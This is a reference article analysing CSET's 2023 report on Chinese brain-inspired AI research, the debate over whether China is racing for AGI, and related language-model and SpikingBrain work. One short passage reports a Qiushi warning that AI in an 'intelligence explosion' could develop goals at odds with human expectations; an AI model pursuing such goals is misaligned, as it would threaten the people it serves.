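# "China's Cognitive AI Research": the 2023 CSET report on brain-inspired routes to general AI

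## What the report examined and what it found

In July 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) released *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of 850 scientific papers by researchers at Chinese institutions. Chinese planners and scientists had said for years that the country meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The report examined whether those scientists' published papers support that claim, and concluded that the effort is real.

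CSET is a research organization at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. It opened in January 2019 and studies how new technologies affect security, mainly for policymakers. William Hannas, the first of the report's four authors, is CSET's lead analyst. He was previously the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, which relies on publicly available material. Huey-Meei Chang specializes in Chinese science and technology, Max Riesenhuber is a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown University Medical Center, and Daniel Chou is a data scientist.

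Brain-inspired AI draws on what neuroscience has learned about how the brain is built or how it works. CSET uses "cognitive AI" to mean AI that aims directly to reproduce human cognition, whether or not it draws on neuroscience. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, therefore count as cognitive AI, although the study did not focus on them.

The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, and the CSET team has not always interpreted it the same way. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous to be useful. After reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the phrase to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, equal it or exceed it. A year later, the team was using "AGI" and "general AI" interchangeably.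 In CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published in January 2025, "general artificial intelligence" meant computers that reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks. So when the 2023 study describes China as working toward AGI, it may not mean that China is seeking AI that matches human ability.

The 2022 report mainly mapped who was doing what, relying on what institutions and scientists announced about themselves. The team promised a follow-up on the research itself, which became the 2023 study. They had already examined the literature in *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which sorted 352 Chinese-language journal papers into ten topics and surveyed Chinese researchers, 49 of whom replied. The 2023 study differed in the size of its collection, the inclusion of English papers, the average publication date (2021, against 2016) and the amount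 of hand selection.

### How the team built its collection

The method has eight steps, five to build the collection and three to interpret it. The team writes search terms in Chinese and English, uses them to search the internet and journal databases, and has an expert filter the results. It then searches again using details from the remaining papers, such as authors and funding codes, and merges everything under consistent names for people and institutions. Finally, experts assess the content and quality of the collection, and the team identifies the main players and judges where the field is going.

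The search terms came from a list of "bottlenecks", things that machine learning did poorly and that ideas from the brain or better algorithms might fix. The authors sorted these into twelve categories: affective computing, applications with a human in the loop, awareness, brain-inspired AI, embodiment, generative models, hardware, memory, pattern recognition learning, perception, reinforcement learning and imagination, and sensemaking.

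The label "Awareness" covers self-consciousness, moral reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. "Memory" means humanlike recall, such as remembering a particular episode, rather than storage capacity. "Hardware" covers chips that imitate the way neurons signal. "Sensemaking" is the broadest of the twelve labels, covering intuition, common sense, causation and language.

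The first searches returned about 500 documents from 2018 to 2022. The team chose this period to capture work done after the 2017 national AI plan. It excluded pure neuroscience and set aside many of the papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study. It kept machine-learning papers that aimed at some human cognitive ability, even if the researchers had not used brain science, because it considered such work brain-inspired in effect. In an endnote, the team defends this choice with Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter if it catches mice.

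That decision considerably broadened the report's scope. In 2020, Hannas and colleagues had distinguished "strong" brain-inspired AI, which models what neurons compute, from "weak" work, which only reproduces a mental skill, and had focused mainly on the strong kind. The 2023 collection mixes the two, so its size doesn't measure how much Chinese AI research draws on neuroscience.

Next the team picked out the most promising papers and searched for whatever else their authors had written. A points rule did the picking:

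- Approval by the study's subject expert earned 2 points.
- A journal ranked in the top half earned 1.
- Money from either of two national research funds, or from a national ministry, earned 1.
- Citations in the top half, adjusted for the year of publication, earned 1.
- Downloads in the top half, with the same adjustment, earned 1. The download figures came from CNKI, a large Chinese journal database.

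A paper needed 3 of the 6 available points. The expert's approval was worth 2, and journal rank, state funding, citations and downloads were worth 1 each. A paper the expert approved therefore needed one of the other four marks, and a paper the expert did not approve needed three.

Papers the expert approved needed only one more point to pass, and funding from the National Natural Science Foundation was enough to supply it. In the 2020 survey, 79 percent of the AI and neuroscience generalists and 92 percent of the specialists in brain-inspired AI reported such funding. The survey was tiny, but it suggests that the expert's approval nearly guaranteed a pass. A paper could still pass if the expert was indifferent to it.

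About a third of the papers met the rule. It only determined whose names to search for, and papers that failed it could stay in the collection. Searching those names added some 130 papers, for a total of 506.

The other 344, two-fifths of the final collection, came from a looser set of searches. The team looked up leading scientists identified in earlier CSET work, followed CNKI's lists of related papers and its classification codes, and read one Chinese AI journal in full for the period. It also went through the websites of Chinese AI institutes and the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of two big international conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI.

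English-language papers were the hardest to work with because of how they print authors' names. Chinese characters usually identify an author clearly, but an English journal may print Zhu Songchun as "Zhu, S.", which could be many people. The team could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English publications to their names in characters, so any count of distinct authors is a little imprecise.

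### What the papers showed

All twelve categories contained papers, which CSET takes as proof that Chinese scientists are working on every area that might in principle support general AI. The team filed 105 papers, or 12 percent, under more than one category. It also found 61 papers about AGI itself as an abstract or philosophical goal.

The papers show that such research exists, but this is unsurprising. The team searched for papers in twelve categories until it had several hundred, and in a scientific system as large as China's, an empty category would have been more surprising. The collection can't show what proportion of Chinese AI research is of this kind, because the team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, "safe cities" and similar applications, along with much work on face, gait and emotion recognition that it judged technically old. The team states that the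 collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general. It did not build a matching collection for any other country.

CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* goes further than the study, saying the papers confirm that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Papers can show what scientists work on, but establishing that it is state policy requires policy documents.

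More than 2,000 people wrote or co-wrote the 850 papers, and CSET infers that interest in general AI is widespread among Chinese researchers. The team recorded only three authors per paper, occasionally four, favouring the first, corresponding and last names on the byline, which gave some 1,760 distinct Chinese authors. Of these, 245 appear on two or more papers, 32 on five or more, and ten on seven or more. The remaining 1,500 or so, about 86 percent, appear once. They could be a large pool of researchers interested in general AI, or many could have written a single paper on robot navigation or transfer learning with no thought of AGI.

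Five of the ten most prolific researchers hold posts at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing: its director Xu Bo, Wang Feiyue, Zeng Yi, Zhang Tielin and Zhang Zhaoxiang. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and Yang Yaodong are at Peking University. The other two are Liu Jianwei of the China University of Petroleum and Wu Fei of Zhejiang University.

CSET points out that the same ten names had appeared in its earlier research on public statements, and counts their reappearance in scientific journals as further support for China's claims. That support is weaker than it looks, because one of the later searches looked up leading scientists from the earlier research, which made the overlap partly a result of the method. The papers do still show that people who talk about AGI also publish on related problems.

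The pattern was similar for institutions. The 2022 report had highlighted 20 organizations with a declared interest in general AI, and 17 of them appeared in the new collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions overall. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but some of it must come from how the papers were found, which included searching the websites of AI institutes and the names of known scientists.

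### Beijing and the 70 percent figure

The authors found papers from 370 Chinese institutions. The four with the most papers are all in Beijing: Peking University (153), CASIA (152), Tsinghua University (139) and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104). Zhejiang University is fifth with 61.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) ranks ninth, with 39 papers, but it matters more to CSET's argument than its rank suggests. The computer-vision researcher Zhu Songchun founded it after returning to China in September 2020 from a long career in the United States, and it had state backing from the start, as CSET describes in a separate study of the institute. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, no other Chinese AI laboratory is as open about making AGI its only mission.

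CSET also reports that in October 2022 BIGAI won national status as host of China's only "National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence". But Peking University's *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a web page from that December, places the laboratory among the university's own institutes, and BIGAI now gives the year as 2023. BIGAI's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a brochure whose title means "Toward General Artificial Intelligence", describes the laboratory as a joint creation with Peking University. Its name now includes "cross-media", which refers to combining sight, sound and language. The accounts may differ because some refer to the award of national status and others to the laboratory's opening. The brochure also records the science ministry's approval, which confirms the national status.

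CSET writes that five Beijing institutions, the top four and BIGAI, "account for 587, or 70 percent" of the collection. The figure 587 is the sum of their individual totals (153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39). But a paper with one author at Peking University and another at BIGAI is included in both totals, so the sum counts it twice. The number of separate papers must be lower than 587 unless no two of the five institutions appeared on the same paper.

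How much lower depends on the overlap, which CSET does not publish. The calculation below is this reference's own, made from CSET's totals.

| Assumption about shared papers | Separate papers | Share of 850 |
|---|---|---|
| The five institutions share none | 587 | 69% |
| All of the Academy university's papers are also CASIA's, all of BIGAI's are also Peking's or Tsinghua's, and nothing else overlaps | 444 | 52% |
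| Every paper from the other four is also a Peking University paper | 153 | 18% |

Neither extreme is believable. The middle row is only an illustration, but it reflects real ties between the institutions. Xu Bo runs CASIA and is also a dean at the Academy's university, and Yang Yaodong belongs to both BIGAI and Peking University. CSET describes BIGAI's work as tightly integrated with that of Peking and Tsinghua.

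CSET reports an average of 3.9 papers per institution. Across 370 institutions, that implies about 1,440 pairings of a paper with an institution, or 1.7 Chinese institutions for each of the 850 papers, so shared papers were evidently common. If the average uses the same counts as the ranking, the five Beijing institutions hold about 41 percent of those pairings, which is a fairer measure of their contribution than 70 percent.

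Beijing still leads by a wide margin on all of these measures, but the data do not support the claim that seven in ten papers come from five addresses. "China's Cognitive AI Research" does not rule out breakthroughs elsewhere in China. It also suggests, from limited data, that Beijing may be the research hub for testing and deployment elsewhere, especially in Wuhan. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues admitted that Wuhan's output had surprised them, even after years of following Chinese AI.

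### Foreign contributions

CSET concludes that foreign contributions support Chinese research on general AI but do not drive it. Authors claimed affiliations in ten places outside mainland China. The United States leads with 66 papers, followed by the United Kingdom with 18 and Australia and Singapore with 11 each. The ten counts add up to 122, so at most about 14 percent of the papers in the collection have an affiliation outside the mainland, since some may be counted more than once. CSET did not count another 13 papers that list the Chinese arms of multinationals such as Microsoft.

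Zhu accounts for much of the American share. He ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 18 years before he founded BIGAI. Scientists at UCLA made 28 of the affiliation claims, compared with four each at Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

Bylines are a narrow way to measure foreign influence. The team recorded only three or four authors per paper, so it could have missed a foreign collaborator in the middle of a long list. Bylines also don't show training abroad or ideas borrowed from published papers. In the 2020 survey, 86 percent of respondents had studied or worked abroad, and 88 percent called foreign collaboration important to their research. Those percentages are rough, with 49 replies from nearly 850 invitations, but they suggest a larger foreign contribution than 14 percent. It is still safe to say that most of the people doing this work do it at Chinese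 institutions.

### What the authors could not see

The authors acknowledge several limits to their study. Governments do not publish their strategic research, so the study could not cover secret work. The authors could not get the full text of Chinese theses and dissertations through Georgetown's library, although the titles suggested that these were on topic more often than the journal articles. They also lacked the time to go through all the bibliographies. Each of these gaps would make the collection too small, so they do not undermine the finding that the research exists, but they make it harder to infer the size of the Chinese effort from the numbers.

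Outsiders also cannot reproduce the selection of papers, as CSET concedes, because it relied on expert opinion. CSET offers its spreadsheet and all 850 selected papers for inspection, so an outsider can read any of them and dispute its inclusion. The lack of reproducibility matters most for the thousands of rejected papers, because a different expert might have drawn the line between "advanced" and routine work elsewhere, which would have changed the mix of topics, authors and cities.

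## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The papers that CSET collected bear on three separate claims:

- Chinese scientists do research that could contribute to AGI.
- The Chinese state wants AGI.
- The Chinese state is racing for AGI, which means that it concentrates money, chips and people on getting there first.

The papers are good evidence for the claim about scientists but weak evidence of what the state wants, because a public grant for work on robot memory or causal reasoning shows only that a funding body liked the project. They are no evidence of a race, since journal articles don't show how much money or computing power the government has committed to AGI.

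The papers also can't show that China is unusual. Transfer learning, planning, vision and common-sense reasoning are ordinary topics in computer science, and some of the papers came from international conferences where researchers from many countries present the same kind of work. The same searches of American or British papers would probably fill all twelve categories too. To show that China stands out, a researcher would have to apply the same search terms and selection standard to another country's papers, then compare the shares. CSET writes that such a comparison would be useful but was not a goal of the study.

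Even within China, the share of such work is unknown. According to an endnote in the study, American and Chinese researchers co-wrote 9,660 AI papers in 2021 alone, compared with 850 papers in CSET's five-year collection. The comparison is rough because the team was selecting papers rather than counting them. It discarded thousands of routine papers, which is consistent with China mainly wanting to put AI to use.

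### The case that the state wants AGI

CSET's argument about the state starts with the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for AI up to 2030. CSET says the plan "names General AI as a key to dominating world AI" and to gaining a first-mover advantage.

The plan's Chinese text does not support that claim. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears once, in a box of research topics, at the end of an item on big-data theory. The "first-mover advantage" in the opening paragraph refers to AI as a whole. The goals for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not in AGI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by China specialists, translates the phrase as "common AI", which suggests they saw little significance in it.

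CSET also reads the plan as recommending brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI. The plan promotes brain-inspired computing but lists it separately from general AI, and no sentence connects the two.

A different passage would have supported CSET's argument better. In a section on hybrid intelligence, the State Council called for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", in DigiChina's translation. Hybrid systems keep a human in the loop, so this isn't quite AGI, but it does show that officials had human-level ability in mind in 2017.

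Stronger evidence came in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes this as the first time the top leaders had used the term. The description comes from a staged debate published in 2025 between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing for AGI, and a "Skeptic", who does not.

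Local governments had already begun to act. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) describes their programmes in the most detail. In May 2023 the city of Beijing announced measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths" to AGI through brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns through a body such as a robot. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew more than 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

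These programmes gave public money to work described by the term, but much of the money was for applications. Anhui and Inner Mongolia ran "innovation application" competitions, and Beijing's measures covered medicine, finance and self-driving cars. A province could run such programmes without expecting anyone to build a machine as capable as a person.

Jamestown goes further, arguing that national policy had made AGI an explicit goal by August 2025. Its quotations don't establish this. It describes Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 as a "tacit endorsement", and the passages it cites from ministries and the State Council concern "general large models", software agents and scientific models. It treats these as AGI or close to it, but by that standard almost any policy that favours general-purpose chatbots would be an AGI policy.

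Sceptics do need to answer Jamestown's argument that Chinese leaders see wide use of AI and frontier research as supporting each other, since use brings in money and political support while research secures independence from foreign technology. If Jamestown is right, a heavy emphasis on applications doesn't prove that the leaders are indifferent to AGI.

### One term, two meanings

Much of this evidence depends on what *tongyong rengong zhineng* means. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, CSET's Hannas and Chang argue that it refers to the same goal as "AGI". They point out that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing as "AGI". They also report that writers use the two terms interchangeably across thousands of Chinese AI documents, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

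CSET's own translators disagree with the report about what Chinese writers mean by "general AI." In a note to *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated article about the founder of BIGAI, they explain that the term usually means broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. They cite a fuller discussion in the 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, who also took the broader view at the time.

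Each reading is probably right about some writers. The history of the term and the habit of adding "AGI" are good evidence of what scientists mean. Officials may use the same words to talk about chatbots, so readers need to interpret each policy document separately.

The best clue to what the Politburo statement meant came a couple of months later in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. Party media often explain important announcements, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an op-ed there that referred to the meeting and contrasted "specialized" AI with "general-purpose" AI. According to the Skeptic, the op-ed used "general-purpose" to mean systems that can do many tasks, not systems that outthink people, and described even those as being at an early stage.

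The Believer responds by citing a later article in the same newspaper. In February 2025, Gao Wen, who is among the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote there that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". The earlier op-ed is better evidence of what the Politburo meant in 2023 because it was about the Politburo's meeting that year. But Gao's article suggests that the advice reaching the leadership had become more ambitious by 2025.

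### What the sceptics think China wants

In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. They also found it unclear whether the top leaders even considered AGI desirable. In their view, the leaders wanted economic growth from spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment like the Manhattan Project.

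The main instrument of this approach is the "AI+" initiative, which the government expanded in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council of China, 2025) urges nearly every industry to adopt AI faster and also backs research on several kinds of AI. The numerical targets in the Chinese text are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents: more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) overstates the 2030 target by describing it as a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy.

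ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds an example of how the bureaucracy interpreted the Politburo's call. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed AGI as a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It described projects to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters about a hundred times as large.

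In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), which is mainly about companies, Kyle Chan finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They talk less about AGI than American companies do, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. This is partly out of necessity, because American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and they have less money than their American competitors. The four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

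The sceptics are persuasive about China's priorities but less so about whether it wants AGI, because an adviser who thinks AGI is decades away may still want China to build it. Work on efficiency is also ambiguous evidence, because a company short of chips would do it whether or not it was aiming for AGI.

### Companies and scientists ahead of the state

Some Chinese companies say openly that they aim to build AGI. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. CSET's collection largely misses these corporate efforts. Its papers date from 2018 to 2022, and none of the twelve institutions with the most papers is a company.

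Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a position between the believers and the sceptics, describing Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon. Companies and senior scientists are pushing for AGI, while the state puts application first. State-backed laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+, and academics explain how human-level AI would help manufacturing or public administration.

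Some of this thinking has reached China's top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo. But other influential figures oppose pursuing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that China should use AI to solve practical development problems and leave AGI to the Americans.

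Qian also warns against judging the Chinese effort by how often people mention AGI. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories treat automating AI development as a main route to AGI, but MiniMax barely presented it that way. Searching for the term would therefore miss some of the most relevant work and include officials who use it to mean only chatbots.

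Qian's account fits the evidence best of the three. It explains why the research exists, why the term keeps appearing in official documents, and why most of the money and targets are for other things.

### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities through 2030. One sentence encourages work on AI agents, embodied AI and other technologies, and calls for exploring paths to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan contains the same phrase, so Trivium's description is accurate only if the earlier mention meant something else or was too minor to count. Either reading is reasonable given where the phrase appeared in 2017.

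Analysts disagree about the new sentence as well. Qian thinks it refers to AGI because the next sentence covers "general-purpose large models" separately. The planners would have had little reason to mention versatile chatbots twice. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI" and notes that the wording omits the comparison with human intelligence found in American definitions.

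Qian's argument from context is the stronger one, and it makes the 2026 plan the best evidence so far that the state wants AGI. The commitment is still modest. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan mentions AI 52 times, but its executive summary does not mention AGI. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, did not mention AGI either. "Explore" is also a cautious verb for a government that sets percentage targets and deadlines elsewhere in its AI policy.

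Statements from the second half of 2026 are mixed. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reported that in July Xi called for AI development and governance to be a global effort and promised more support to developing countries. In September, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) described a strategy of winning users abroad with cheap models that anyone can download. VandeHei also found that month that China was focused on adoption and state control, and put its best models about half a year behind America's, on a fraction of the investment.

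By November the language had become more dramatic. *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this warning and comments from Chinese laboratories about AI that improves itself, such as Zhipu's wish for its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

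The *Qiushi* warning weakens the older claim that Beijing doesn't take very powerful AI seriously, because people don't usually worry about a technology they consider impossible. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says several experts had long insisted on that claim. The warning doesn't show, however, that Beijing has decided to build such AI first, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

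### What a race would look like

ChinaTalk sided with its Skeptic in 2025, but said it might change its mind if the government or major investors began radically centralizing resources and also changed their public tone. The tone has since shifted somewhat, but the evidence on resources is more important, and so far it suggests that China is not racing to build AGI.

A government racing to build AGI would gather its chips into a few very large clusters and give them to its strongest teams. In early 2025 the Skeptic pointed out that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but that they were spread across small clusters, many of them underused. The Believer blamed American export controls for the lack of larger clusters.

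The 15th Five-Year Plan contains some evidence for each side. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the planners want to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium describes a different priority, a national network that sends work to underused data centres to get more out of China's existing chips. The central government is also taking more control over where local officials build data centres. That could make it easier to concentrate computing power later, but the stated purpose is to stop waste.

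Chip imports are more revealing. Chan reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. Leaders who believed that AGI was a few years away, and that the first country to build it would win, would have had strong reasons to take every chip available. The decision makes more sense for a government preparing for a long contest and seeking self-sufficiency.

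The clearest sign that China is racing to build AGI would be a dedicated national project with its own budget, a leader with real authority and a deadline for reaching some level of ability, rather than a target for adoption. The National Key Laboratory run by BIGAI and Peking University is dedicated to general AI, but a single laboratory falls far short of a national mobilization. China's earlier AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and, in the Skeptic's account, funded dozens of small research projects. The Bank of China's programme, announced in January 2025, provides one trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation.

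A race would probably also change how Chinese companies release their models. Most of China's leading models are free to download, which helps the companies win users but also lets foreign competitors study the models. If officials began telling companies to keep their best models private, it would suggest that the officials had come to value a lead more than wide adoption.

The number of competitors in China is also worth watching, because if the state decided to race, it would probably steer chips and researchers toward a few of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

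## Whether imitating the brain leads to general AI

A country that isn't racing to build AGI could still reach it first by choosing a better route. In 2023, CSET examined imitating human cognition as a route. It reported, as a shared assumption among Chinese researchers and not as a finding, that a machine that worked as people do should avoid the bottlenecks of machine learning, because people already reason, learn from a few examples and use little energy.

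Imitating the brain has worked before. In its January 2025 report on language models, CSET cites AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. AlphaGo combined layered neural networks, which resemble how the brain processes sensory input, with reinforcement learning, which resembles learning from reward. But its designers borrowed these two broad principles and left out nearly everything else about the brain. The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show which of its features engineers have to copy.

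Max Riesenhuber, the neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2023 report, has a more specific objection to language models, which *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes. He argues that their words are not grounded in experience. A child learns what "hot" means partly by touching something hot, but a language model has to infer the meaning from how "hot" relates to other words. Riesenhuber thinks this leaves the model prone to misreading and to hallucination, the confident invention of facts. Hannas and colleagues don't think adding pictures and video solves this, because those too are people's depictions of the world.

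Leading Chinese scientists make similar criticisms, but they disagree about the remedy. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's founder, wants a different foundation. In statements that CSET collected, he compares China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zeng Yi of CASIA wants to mirror the structure of the brain. Others would keep the models and add to them. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thinks that scaling up "still has a long way to go" but that human-level AI also needs to be embodied. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University would combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics. CASIA's director, Xu Bo, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming expect interaction with an environment to help the models progress toward general AI.

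CSET also searched for Chinese papers on both AGI and language models. It kept 63 of the 78 it found and highlighted 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Several of those are about better ways to prompt or fine-tune the models, which is ordinary work on improving the technology. Chinese scientists clearly know the weaknesses, but the list is poor evidence that they are turning away from language models.

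CSET was more cautious in its 2023 report, "China's Cognitive AI Research". It wrote that modelling human cognition might not be the fastest or most likely way to AGI, and that the dispute with supporters of language models was "far from resolved". The report's thesis is also hard to refute because CSET counts language models as cognitive AI. A Chinese language model that reached AGI would therefore confirm the thesis just as well as a working copy of the brain. The narrower claim from 2025, that language models will stall without something more like a brain, is the one worth testing.

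### Language models since January 2025

In January 2025 CSET argued that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that no theory supported the hope that reasoning would emerge from better word prediction. It judged that improvements such as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, left the underlying problem unsolved.

Less than two years later, a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of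 the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude can't have memorized the proof, because nobody had written one before, and a proof checker would have rejected fluent nonsense. Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude didn't work alone, but the proof does refute the idea that models of this kind can't reason.

Developers now train the leading language models further by reinforcement learning and give them tools, so a defender of CSET could reply that these models do more than predict words. Reinforcement learning does owe something to the study of animals. But if every useful addition counts as brain-inspired, the claim that language models need brain-inspired additions can't be tested.

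Hallucination remains a weakness. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses on questions that it can't answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and rates of 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model with a lower rate doesn't necessarily know more, since it may just admit ignorance more often. None of these models has a body, so grounding can't explain the gaps between them. Differences in training are a more likely explanation.

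The grounding argument is stronger for physical tasks. Mathematics is a poor test of it, because people don't learn about prime numbers through touch. AI abilities also remain uneven within office work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

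The strongest argument for imitating the brain is its efficiency. Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Also, no model in the results above was shown to keep learning after its training ended, as people do.

### What China's strongest models are

China's best-known recent advance also came from large language models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), K3 was the largest open model in the world and came close to the best closed models in overall tests. It can also interpret images and take in a million tokens at once.

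A state broadcaster has reason to overpraise a Chinese model, and VandeHei gives a less favorable estimate, that China is about half a year behind. Moonshot designed Kimi K3's architecture itself, so the model may differ from a standard language model in some details. But it is still a product of scaling, the strategy that Zhu says cannot lead to general AI.

### SpikingBrain

The best-documented product of the brain-inspired programme is SpikingBrain, a family of models from CASIA. Xu Bo, one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection, co-supervised the first version. A *China Science Daily* profile by Zhao Guangli (2026), *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* ("A Young Team's Unconventional Exploration"), traces the project to 2023. The team's leader, Li Guoqi, noted that ordinary networks treat each neuron as a simple point and gain ability by adding more neurons. Li wanted units with rich internal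 dynamics, like real neurons. In 2024 the team won a place in a state programme that gives young scientists stable funding for risky research.

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) made a brain-like model by changing parts of an existing one, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and training it further on about 150 billion tokens. That is roughly 2 percent of what a new model would need, because the converted model keeps most of what Qwen had already learned. It was also an achievement to do the training on hundreds of Chinese-made MetaX chips.

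The most important change was to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. For each token the model computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, all lists of numbers. In the simplest version, it updates the summary *S* and reads out the result *o* like this:

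Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ  and  oₜ = qₜSₜ

Computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the summary stays the same size. SpikingBrain-7B also uses a gate that lets old content fade. Half of its layers work this way, while the other half apply ordinary attention to only roughly the latest 4,000 tokens.

The drawback of the mixed design is poorer recall. Pan and colleagues compared the designs on a smaller model. It found an item hidden in a text of about 8,000 tokens 98 percent of the time with full attention and 44 percent of the time with the mixed design.

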